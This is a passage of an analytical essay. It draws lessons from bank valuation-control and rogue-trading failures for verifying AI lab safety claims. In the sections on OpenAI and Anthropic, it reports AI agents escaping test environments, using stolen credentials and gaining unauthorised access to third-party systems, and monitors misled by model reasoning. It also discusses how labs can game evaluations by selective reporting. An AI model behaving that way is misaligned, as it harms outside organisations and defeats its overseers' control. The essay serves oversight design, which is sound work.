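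Valuation control then applied a tolerance of 6 basis points for the main US index. Each basis point on the ten-year contract was worth nearly $50 million to the office, so the contract's mark could be wrong by almost $300 million and still pass. The traders knew the limit and discussed how much of it they had left. When a mark failed, valuation control moved it only to the edge of the permitted range. In March these corrections removed $17 million, about 3% of the total gap of $512 million.

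Under the procedure that the bank's Controller later described, valuation control had discretion to adjust any difference between a trader's mark and the midpoint. It hardly used this power to overrule the traders.

Part of the explanation is that the group wasn't very good at its job. On 30 March, the last business day of the quarter, the bank's internal auditors criticised it for using models that nobody had reviewed, documenting its tolerances poorly and giving too little thought to reserves. The group's spreadsheets also contained two calculation errors that made the gap look smaller. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main US supervisor, noted that the bank had no concentration reserve for the portfolio, although it held more than $80 billion in one index. The bank had a separate reserve for contracts that were hard to sell, which it raised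 from $33 million to $186 million in April and to more than $700 million by August.

The traders could influence even the outside prices. The office had sold a net $65 billion of insurance through the ten-year US contract, and it gained whenever the contract's price fell. The CFTC found that the traders sold heavily on 29 February, just before the month-end test of their marks. Even if a checker took an accurate market price that evening, the traders might have helped push it down.

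A better team might still have approved the marks. In April and May the bank's Controller, Shannon Warren, led a special review that included valuation experts from the investment bank, the division that deals with clients and other banks. The reviewers could see that the marks had drifted to the edge of the range. When Alistair Webster, a senior accountant, asked Martin-Artajo about this, Martin-Artajo replied that the office had been trading heavily at those prices, but the trades in the table are inconsistent with his answer.

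Even so, Warren's memo of 10 May left out the drift and upheld the marks as "consistent with industry practices". The bank's outside auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, agreed. Accounting rules and bank policy allowed judgement within the dealers' range, so the reviewers were willing to accept any quarterly loss from $719 million to $1.2 billion. The traders had also assured them that the marks were honest estimates.

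### How the mismarking ended

Several of the traders' counterparties, who had collateral at stake, objected to the valuations, and the disputes peaked at $690 million. One of the counterparties was JPMorgan's own investment bank, which valued identical contracts at the midpoint. JPMorgan first approved credit trading in the Chief Investment Office in 2006 on the basis that the office would use the investment bank's prices, but the subcommittee found little or no evidence that the office was doing so in 2012.

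The disputes led Ashley Bacon, the deputy chief risk officer, to look into the marks. In May he ordered the office to use the same independent pricing service as the investment bank. That ended the mismarking and settled the disputes in the counterparties' favour.

On 9 May, OCC examiners asked whether the office had mismarked its positions, and the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, flatly denied it. The bank changed its view in June, after investigators listened to the traders' recorded phone calls, which UK rules required it to keep. It restated its first-quarter results on 13 July, reducing revenue by $660 million. Drew had already resigned, and the bank dismissed Iksil, Martin-Artajo and the head of the London office.

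The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, nearly all of it because of the positions. The false marks only moved $660 million of losses from one quarter to the next. Accurate marks might have limited the damage by alerting managers sooner, since the office added $40 billion of positions in March and Drew didn't order the traders to stop until the 23rd. But the office had other warnings. It breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times between January and April, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limit.

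According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), senior managers knew by late April that using the investment bank's prices would have added about $750 million to the quarter's losses. They had also learned that valuation control was "woefully ineffective" and not independent enough of the traders. But they didn't properly tell the board's audit committee before the bank filed its quarterly report. JPMorgan admitted the facts and paid about $920 million in penalties to four agencies.

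In January 2013, the OCC listed poor control over trade valuation and inadequate internal audit among JPMorgan Chase's deficiencies. The bank set up a valuation governance forum for its Chief Investment Office and another for the whole firm. The Federal Reserve's order requiring better risk management and auditing stayed in force until June 2019 (*Fed terminates 2013 enforcement action against JPMorgan Chase & Co*, regreport.info, 2019).

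This valuation control group was separate from the traders on paper, but it clearly wasn't independent of them. More separation might not have been enough either, because the Controller and the outside auditor were further removed from the traders and still upheld the marks. Bacon succeeded because he was senior enough to impose a simple rule and because the counterparties kept pressing the issue.

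### Effective challenge

US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism that changes what a bank does. The Federal Reserve and the OCC used it in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the models banks use to make decisions. They wrote that it depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the people who built the model, and when their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism. They need enough technical skill to find the model's faults. Their influence comes from formal authority, their standing in the bank and support from senior managers.

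The guidance was about nine months old when the Chief Investment Office replaced its model for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. The office was over its limit at the time, and its analysts argued that the old model overstated the risk. The new model cut the estimate in half, which ended the breach and let the traders take more risk. The bank later found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas, and it went back to the old one. Even with the guidance published, evidently no one at the bank had the influence to stop a convenient model.

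In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, but its elements are now expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives are discussed separately, as a possible conflict between the groups that develop and validate models.

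The supervisors now hold that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. The London Whale case partly supports them, since the structure looked respectable but the review was poor. But outsiders can check a reporting line much more easily than rigour, and a lab that wants to avoid separating its checkers from its developers could quote their guidance. Supervisors also won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and they excluded generative and agentic AI from it because these are new and changing quickly.

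A lab could measure its checkers' influence by how much of each disagreement their review closes. In the hacking example, the developers reported 12 successes and the verification team 31. If the lab's final report gives 14, the team has closed 2/19 of the gap, or about 11%. JPMorgan's valuation control group closed 3% in March 2012. A team could achieve 100% by raising only the objections it expected to win, so the lab would also have to publish the size and number of the disagreements.

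### Do influential risk officers make banks safer?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) tried to measure risk managers' influence at large, publicly traded US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They recorded whether each company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. They then combined these measures into a single index, using a statistical method that picks out what the measures have in common.

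Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average return on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

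This is better evidence than a single scandal, but it doesn't prove that powerful risk officers caused the difference. A cautious board might pay its risk officer well, but it would have avoided dangerous loans anyway. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that a bad year explains the score, but it doesn't rule out the board's caution as an explanation. The study also measures risk management across whole companies, and a company-wide score could easily have missed the weakness in one office at JPMorgan, which had a reputation for excellent risk management.

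A checker with high standing can also use it to defend the people being checked. Hogan, the most senior risk officer at JPMorgan, wrote in April that the collateral disputes were not "a good sign" about the office's valuation process. But in May he told supervisors that nobody had mismarked anything.

### OpenAI's dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

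The first reports gave mainly the company's account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. The company didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

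The researchers answered with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

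OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers had also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who annoy it. Banks also rightly dismiss staff who leak client information. Neither account involves an attempt to overrule a safety claim, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a verification team that tried.

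It may still affect how willing such a team would be to try. The three researchers feared that what OpenAI said about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Suppose an employee would forfeit $4 million in shares if dismissed, and thinks a serious objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal. Raising the objection then has an expected cost of $200,000. If the news raises the employee's estimate of the risk to 10%, the expected cost doubles to $400,000. The estimate can rise even if the dismissals were fully justified, because colleagues who can't see the reasons have to guess how likely they are to be dismissed too.

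### Who loses when the number is wrong

JPMorgan's shareholders bore the $6.2 billion loss and the penalties from the London Whale trades, so a board acting purely in their interests should have wanted strong checks on the traders. Banks can also harm outsiders, and the subcommittee pointed out that taxpayers may have to finance bailouts. But in an ordinary mismarking case, the bank's shareholders lose money when the checker fails.

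At an AI lab, much of the harm from an understated danger would fall on people who own no part of the company. Suppose a verification team wants a delay that would cost the lab $500 million, and the delay would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit to everyone is

$10 trillion × 0.0001 = $1 billion,

which is twice the cost. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, about what investors paid for Anthropic in November, the most they could save is

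$1.5 trillion × 0.0001 = $150 million.

A board that cared only about shareholders would therefore overrule the team, even if it accepted all of the team's figures. When a bank's board overrules valuation control, it is usually mistaken about its own interests, but this lab's board would be acting in its shareholders' interests.

Legal liability is one possible remedy. If victims could sue for all the harm a model caused, the lab would have to count damage to outsiders among its own costs. This could work well for harms of a few billion dollars, provided the victims could prove what caused the harm. It can't solve the problem in the example, where the $150 million is already based on the lab losing everything it has.

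Regulators can punish a false claim before it harms anyone, so the penalty doesn't have to depend on the size of a disaster. JPMorgan paid $920 million in penalties, more than the $660 million it had misreported. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with a delay that costs $500 million. Regulators also have to notice the problem. In early 2012, JPMorgan regularly reported to the OCC that it was breaching its risk limits, and the subcommittee found no evidence that the OCC asked about the trades behind the breaches.

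A lab also has a reputation to lose with customers, investors and its own staff. Labs sometimes accept commercial costs for safety, as Anthropic did with its November pause. Executives would suffer personally in a worldwide disaster, so they have a stake in safety that doesn't depend on the share price.

These motives are weakest when executives sincerely believe that the danger is small. Michael Cavanagh, who led JPMorgan's inquiry, concluded that the London traders had deliberately mismarked their positions but also thought their strategy was a winning one and the market was wrong. Executives who have spent years building a model could be just as confident that a worrying test result is wrong, and could ignore their checkers in good faith. The checkers therefore need some protection that doesn't depend on executives agreeing with them.

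### Protecting the checker

The simplest protection is to make the checkers' pay independent of release dates. Removing release targets from their bonuses isn't enough if they also own shares. A checker with $5 million of the lab's stock loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 2%. The lab could pay checkers entirely in cash, or buy out new checkers' shares at a fixed price when they join. This would be expensive, and the lab might struggle to recruit checkers while their colleagues were getting rich from their shares. A long payment schedule that the lab couldn't cancel after a dispute would also help, because checkers would have less to lose by objecting.

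A lab could also give only its board the power to dismiss the head of the team. In a case like OpenAI's, independent directors could examine the evidence and say publicly whether the dismissal was related to a safety disagreement, without revealing the confidential information. The company would still need to be able to suspend someone's access immediately if it suspected a leak.

JPMorgan's audit committee shows how little a board can do when managers control what it hears. The head of the checking team would need to meet regularly with the directors without executives present. The board would also have to approve any cuts to the team's budget, computing power or access to models, since executives can weaken a team without dismissing anyone.

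A required sign-off is a stronger protection, but the lab has to decide what the checkers are signing. Valuation control decides what a bond is worth, but not whether the bank should own it. A verification team could similarly have the final say on the test result while executives decide whether to release the model. In the hacking example, executives could still argue that the safeguards are good enough, but the safety claim would have to use the team's 31 successes rather than the developers' 12.

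This division also gives the team a narrower question that it can answer with evidence. A veto over the release would make the team responsible for commercial and political judgements it isn't qualified to make. Executives would then have a strong reason to appoint someone agreeable. For the broad judgement that a risk is "low", the sign-off could confirm only that the report includes the team's own rating.

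The checker's sign-off should be required by default. JPMorgan's valuation control group could correct traders' marks at its discretion, so it had to start an argument each time it wanted to correct one. If the checker's figure goes into the report unless someone overrules it, the developers have to start the argument instead. The requirement also has to cover more than public releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and a sign-off required only before release would not have stopped them.

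Finally, executives who overrule the team should have to record their reason and sign it. This takes almost no effort and prevents them from claiming later that nobody warned them. But the reason they record can be a bad one. The Controller's memo gave reasons for upholding the traders' marks, and the bank abandoned the memo's conclusion within about two months. The recorded phone calls were far more informative, because the traders were talking to each other rather than writing a justification. A lab should therefore keep the messages and test logs behind each dispute, along with the team's original figure, where neither side can edit them.

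Somebody outside management should read the overrides together. Any single one may be reasonable, because the checkers will sometimes be wrong. But suppose the lab's executives settle ten disputes in a year and choose the more reassuring answer every time. If each side were equally likely to be right and the disputes were unrelated, the chance that the reassuring answer was right in all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Those assumptions are rough, but such a record would be a good reason for the board to ask an outside auditor to reopen some of the cases.

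## Whether the checker sees everything that should be checked

Valuation control can miss a disaster even when it has independent prices and the power to overrule traders, because it starts from the bank's own list of positions. If a rogue trader leaves a position off that list or adds an invented one, the total can be badly wrong even if every price is right.

Suppose a trader secretly buys $1 billion of index futures, contracts that gain or lose money as a share index rises or falls. If the trader never records them, valuation control has nothing to price. If the trader records them along with an invented sale of the same amount, the bank appears to have no exposure at all. When the index falls by 5%, the books show

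−$50 million (real futures) + $50 million (invented sale) = 0.

Both entries use the correct index level, so both pass price verification. But the exchange still demands $50 million from the bank, and nobody owes the bank anything on the invented sale. To catch the false entry, a bank needs completeness controls, which check that its books contain every real position and no false ones.

### Barings and account 88888

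Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. For about two and a half years he made unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and put the losses in a secret account numbered 88888. His authorised job was arbitrage, which meant buying Japanese futures on one exchange and selling them on another when the prices differed slightly. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) explains that managers thought this arbitrage carried little risk because it left no open position.

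He could do this because he also ran the back office, which processed and settled his trades. The Herald reported that he hid the account from Barings in London, sent false reports and entered false trades. Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million but left out £185 million of that year's losses, so the bank had lost about £83 million.

The Singapore office's requests for cash gave Barings' managers in London their best chance to notice that something was wrong. Matched futures positions need deposits at both exchanges, but they shouldn't keep needing more cash overall, because a loss on one exchange is offset by a gain on the other. Yet Singapore kept asking for more, and by just before the collapse Barings had sent it twice the group's capital.

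Kenneth Clarke, the UK finance minister, told Parliament that nobody in London had independently checked the requests for money or tried to reconcile them to any known trading position (Hansard, 1995). He was presenting the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, but didn't ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of clients' collateral. Some information about the secret account also reached London, but nobody analysed it.

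In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but Barings didn't do it. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million discrepancy in margin payments, the cash an exchange collects to cover losses, and identified the account as 88888, The Independent reported. The same month, the outside auditors found a discrepancy of 7.7 billion yen (about $82 million), and for two weeks they couldn't get a satisfactory explanation from Leeson, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. When Barings finally decided to reconcile the client loans, it gave the job to a regional operations director and Leeson himself, The Independent reported.

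In late February, Leeson's immediate superior demanded full details of what he was doing. Warner and Boggan's *BARING THE CITY breaking the bank* says Leeson told him he had to visit his wife in hospital and never returned. His colleagues then found the account. The losses had reached £827 million, and closing the positions raised them to £927 million. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million. Eight weeks earlier, the hidden losses had been a little over £200 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived them.

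### Société Générale's invented trades

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid real positions behind invented trades. Unlike Leeson, he didn't control settlement, so he cancelled each invented trade before anyone tried to confirm or settle it. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inquiry, counted 947 such trades. Kerviel favoured trades with start dates well in the future, because the bank didn't confirm them until a few days before they started. By then he had replaced them with new ones.

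He hid profits and losses in a similar way. On 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The two trades left him with no shares and an invented loss of €22.7 million, which cancelled out part of a real gain that he couldn't explain.

The fraud began in 2005 with fairly small positions, which became enormous from early 2007. In the first weeks of 2008 Kerviel bought €49 billion of index futures. His whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million, but the bank applied it to the desk's net position, and his invented sales kept the net figure small.

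The inquiry found 39 alerts directly linked to Kerviel's fraud. In May 2007 staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's records and those of a subsidiary. In July the operations staff found a €7 billion trade booked to a counterparty that didn't exist. Staff mostly followed their procedures, which required them to clear up discrepancies but didn't require them to check whether the trader's explanation was true. Kerviel would cancel or correct the trade, and the alert would go away. He also spread his fake trades across different types, which meant he dealt with the same people less often.

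A few real checks might have been enough. If staff had independently investigated a random one in twenty alerts, the chance of investigating at least one of the 39 would have been 1 − 0.95³⁹, or about 86%. But staff were short of time, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the bank's control staff hadn't kept pace with its trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

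At the end of 2007, Kerviel was using eight invented forwards, which are private agreements to trade at a set price on a later date, to hide a profit of about €1.5 billion. He had first booked them with a company inside the group, and in early January he changed the counterparty to an outside broker. The bank's daily risk report then showed a huge exposure to that broker. An employee asked Kerviel about it, and later admitted that she hadn't understood his answer. He cancelled the forwards on 9 January, and the risk staff closed the case. A routine calculation of the bank's capital finally exposed him.

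But the finance department had received a copy of the trades on 8 January for its year-end capital calculation. Cancelling the eight forwards in the live system hadn't removed them from that copy, and on 15 January the calculation showed that they required far too much capital. Kerviel spent three days giving new explanations. He named a different bank as the true counterparty and supplied forged emails as evidence. On Saturday 19 January the bank checked with that counterparty and learned that the trade was fictitious. Société Générale closed out the positions over three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profit.

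Mediapart reports that Kerviel admitted inventing the trades but insisted that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they denied. The inquiry sided with the superiors, but it was the bank's own, and the number of alerts makes it harder to believe that nobody suspected anything.

The same method worked at UBS, where the London trader Kweku Adoboli lost $2.3 billion in 2011 on trades he concealed with invented offsetting ones, some with deferred settlement dates (FSA, *Final Notice*, 2012). In 2008, UBS had reviewed its defences against rogue trading because of the Société Générale case.

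### Controls for missing and invented trades

The most basic control is to separate trading from settlement, so that a trader who invents a trade needs someone else to process it. That separation would have made Leeson's fraud much harder. At Société Générale the two functions were separate, but the operations staff relied on the trader to explain his own trades.

Confirming trades with counterparties gives the bank evidence from somebody who would have to pay. The bank must contact the counterparty itself, because a trader can forge a reply, and must do so soon after the trade, before the trader has time to cancel it. Trades with other companies in the same group need confirmation too, since Société Générale didn't require it and Kerviel took advantage of that.

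Reconciling positions to cash works even when the trader has falsified every entry in the books. For futures,

expected margin payment = net position × fall in price.

If the index falls by 1%, a position of €49 billion costs €490 million in cash that day, whereas a position at the desk's €125 million limit costs €1.25 million. The difference is obvious to anyone who looks at the account separately. But Société Générale paid its margin calls as one daily total for each clearing firm, and inspectors who later compared those totals with Kerviel's futures couldn't establish any direct correlation. One account at the clearing firm held only the business of Kerviel's main trading centre. By early November 2007, it made up as much as 60% of the net deposits that the bank's equity derivatives division owed the firm in Frankfurt. The firm sent those figures every day, but the staff who received them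 only had to cover the total and didn't know whose account it was.

A bank should also review cancelled and amended trades, since a trader who invents a trade has to cancel or amend it before it settles. Société Générale had no such control. UBS had one, but it sent the reports on one type of trade to a supervisor who no longer oversaw the desk. The reports on futures didn't work until 26 August 2011, less than three weeks before UBS discovered the losses, and then they went only to the traders.

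Compulsory leave is a simple way to interrupt a fraud that needs constant attention, because an invented trade approaches its confirmation date whether or not the trader is at work. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) proposed two consecutive weeks of leave. When banks objected that national labour law might not allow this, CEBS accepted a "desk holiday", in which the employee keeps working but loses access to the trading systems, in its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010). Kerviel's managers formally raised his reluctance to take leave four times but accepted his excuses.

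CEBS expected national supervisors to apply its final guidelines by 30 June 2011. The period for which the FSA fined UBS began that same month. Banks are still finding gaps. In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned them about failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

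### Citigroup's unauthorised model

A trade can be in the books and still escape a control if the bank puts it through the wrong process. International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Citigroup's British securities unit had calculated the risk of certain trades with an internal model that regulators hadn't authorised for them. When Citigroup applied the standard method, the unit's risk-weighted assets rose by about $35 billion, and the bank had to put in more capital. The unit said it had still met its minimum requirements.

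At the 4.5% minimum, a bank must hold about $1.6 billion of the best-quality capital against $35 billion of risk-weighted assets. A reviewer who examined only the model might have found nothing wrong with it. Someone had to compare the trades going through the model with the trades it was approved for to catch the error. A lab could make the same mistake by testing its safeguards on one model and then relying on the results for a later one.

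### Anthropic's fourth incident

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had deliberately been run without the usual safeguards against hacking.

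Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, from hacking tests in which the company thought a model might have reached the internet. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering records for METR. In September it disclosed that the missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

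The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

This was closer to Barings' unanalysed information than to a hidden account. Anthropic had the January transcript, and nothing suggests that anyone tried to conceal it, but the company made safety claims for about seven months without knowing about it. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in March, noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was right, but a reviewer can't ask about a test run that the lab itself has overlooked.

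Two of the four models involved were never released to the public. One was the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a copy saved during training), and the other was an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. A checker who examined only released models would have missed both.

Anthropic also had to withdraw its July explanation that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the internet was part of a simulation, as their written reasoning said. After more thorough tests, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment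 as simulated. Société Générale's staff made a similar mistake when they accepted Kerviel's explanations without checking the trades.

### Tests that never reach the report

A lab could also leave out results on purpose. Suppose the developers run 20 tests for dangerous abilities, three give alarming results, and the risk report covers only the other 17. A verification team could rerun those 17 with its own tools, find every score correct, and still miss the other three. In the same way, a bank's valuation control team can verify the price of every position it sees and miss one that has been hidden.

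A subtler problem arises when a lab repeats a single test and reports only the best-looking result. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each hacking task, independently of the others, and the lab's danger threshold is 25 successes out of 100. The model will score below the threshold in about 11% of runs. If the lab runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, it has about a 45% chance of getting under the threshold. With ten runs, the chance is about 70%. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, and the developers may sincerely believe that the higher scores came from faulty runs.

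Some runs are faulty because software crashes, a grader breaks, or someone loads the wrong checkpoint. A lab therefore can't promise to report every run as a valid result, but it can record that each faulty run happened and why it doesn't count.

### A register of models and tests

A lab could adapt the banks' completeness controls, starting with a register of every model it has trained and every test it has run.

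| Bank control | Possible counterpart at a lab | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record of positions | Register of all models, checkpoints and test runs | Claims that cover only the released model |
| Prompt confirmation of trades | Tests declared in advance, with outside testers keeping their own lists | Tests dropped because of their results |
| Reconciliation to cash and margin | Reconciliation of the register to computing records | Runs missing from the register |
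| Review of cancelled trades | Review of abandoned and repeated runs | Repeating a test until it gives a good score |
| Compulsory leave | Other staff running the tests for two weeks | Results that depend on one person's handling |

For each model, the register would list every saved copy, who can use it and which safeguards are running. It would identify each copy by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the model the lab released has a different hash from the one it tested, the lab would have to explain the difference. A long training run might produce hundreds of copies, and testing them all would be wasteful. The verification team could test the ones that employees or AI agents use, plus a random few of the rest.

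The lab would declare its tests before it had any results, recording the tasks, number of attempts, tools, scoring rules and threshold for each. It could add tests later, with a date and a reason, but it couldn't quietly remove one. If the lab declares five runs, its safety claim has to include all five scores. This removes the 45% chance of slipping under the threshold, and nobody has to prove bad faith.

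Outside testers would keep their own lists of runs, and the lab would compare those lists with its register every month. The comparison would have to include tests that outsiders run on their own systems. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. A search limited to runs inside Anthropic might miss such an incident.

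Abandoned runs should be checked as carefully as banks should check cancelled trades. Suppose developers abandon and repeat ten runs in a year, and in nine cases the abandoned run was heading for a more alarming score than its replacement. If their reasons had nothing to do with the scores, this would happen in nine or more of the ten cases only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). Reports of abandoned runs should go to the verification team as well as the developers. At UBS, reports on futures went only to the traders.

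### Matching the register to computing records

A register that developers fill in by hand has the same weakness as Leeson's books. The lab needs a second record that they don't control, and computing power is a good candidate because no model can train or run without it. The check would be

unexplained computing = chip-hours used − chip-hours of all registered jobs,

where a chip-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. The first figure should come from the staff who run the data centre, or from the cloud company's systems if the lab rents its chips. Taking it from the developers would repeat Allfirst's mistake of letting the trader supply the checker's data.

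Suppose a lab's 20,000 chips run for a 30-day month, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and the registered jobs account for 14.1 million. The gap of 300,000 chip-hours is only 2% of the total, but it could contain many unregistered tests. A test of 100 tasks that each keep one chip busy for 20 hours takes 2,000 chip-hours, so 150 such tests would fit. They would go unnoticed in the total, as Kerviel's margin payments did.

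The lab should therefore compare the records team by team. If the testing team has 500 of the chips, a 2% gap in its own usage comes to about 7,200 chip-hours, enough for fewer than four tests. Better still, the scheduling software should refuse chips to any job that lacks a register entry. Someone would then have to get around the software to do an unregistered run, which is much harder to explain away than forgetting to fill in a form.

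A large training run is easier to find than a test. A run that used 5,000 chips for two months would take 7.2 million chip-hours, a quarter of the lab's computing capacity over that time. A lab would struggle to hide a powerful internal model from anyone who could see the lab's computing records, even if it never mentioned the model in a report.

### What the records would still miss

A developer can register a dangerous-capability test under a false description, such as "debugging", and the chip-hours would still match. To catch this, the verification team would have to open a random sample of jobs and check what they did, as an auditor might phone the counterparties to a random sample of trades.

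Some important discoveries use almost no computing power. A researcher might talk to a new model for an hour, learn that it gives frighteningly good advice on making a weapon, and never run a formal test. The chip records would not reveal that conversation, however tight the tolerance. The lab would need a way for the researcher to report it, and a rule that sends such reports to the verification team. The lab's computing records would also omit anything a thief did with stolen weights on other machines.

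Even a complete register also leaves out the tests that nobody thought of. Anthropic says it had never tested its models in a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that had no intended solution within its scope. The company could have registered, declared and reconciled every test it ran and still not have anticipated how its models would behave in such an exercise.

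Finally, no lab can closely read hundreds of millions of transcripts. In Anthropic's wider search, the first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose a verification team closely read a random 3,000 of these and found nothing wrong. The true rate of incidents could still be as high as 0.1%, or 472,000 incidents, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would include none about 5% of the time. A random sample can therefore catch a common problem that the scan overlooks, but to find four incidents among 481 million transcripts, the lab has to know what signs to search for.

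## What could serve as a reserve in AI safety

Some doubt about what a model can do will remain even if a verification team sees every test. Banks account for this kind of doubt through reserves and, in the EU, through the capital deduction set by the 90% test. An AI lab could do something similar if it had to give up money or time for an uncertain safety claim before any harm occurred.

### What doubt about Astra cost OpenAI

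On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's tool use. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after restricting the model for 25 days because the rating might apply.

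OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the restrictions used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. At that rate, a lab that spends $50 million a month running a model would spend another $10 million on monitoring. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Doubt about Astra was one reason for the delays. Another was that OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach it discovered only a week later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

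The precautions also burdened customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first, and that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. People who wanted to use Astra to find flaws in their own software had to wait because attackers might misuse it.

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to release a model with only the standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. The rule rightly put the burden of proof on the lab, which had to add stronger safeguards if it couldn't show that its model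 was far enough from the thresholds.

Doubt can also lead to a much less burdensome requirement, such as writing a report. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Because of that difficulty, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report takes staff time to write but doesn't restrict what anyone can do with the model.

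### Margins below the danger line

A lab can also allow for doubt by leaving a margin between the test score at which it responds and the level it considers dangerous. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include such margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer. Roughly, the company was supposed to be able to scale a model up by a factor of six, counting both computing power and better algorithms, before it reached a danger threshold. A buffer like this lasts for less time when progress is faster. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's current policy, a sixfold buffer lasts

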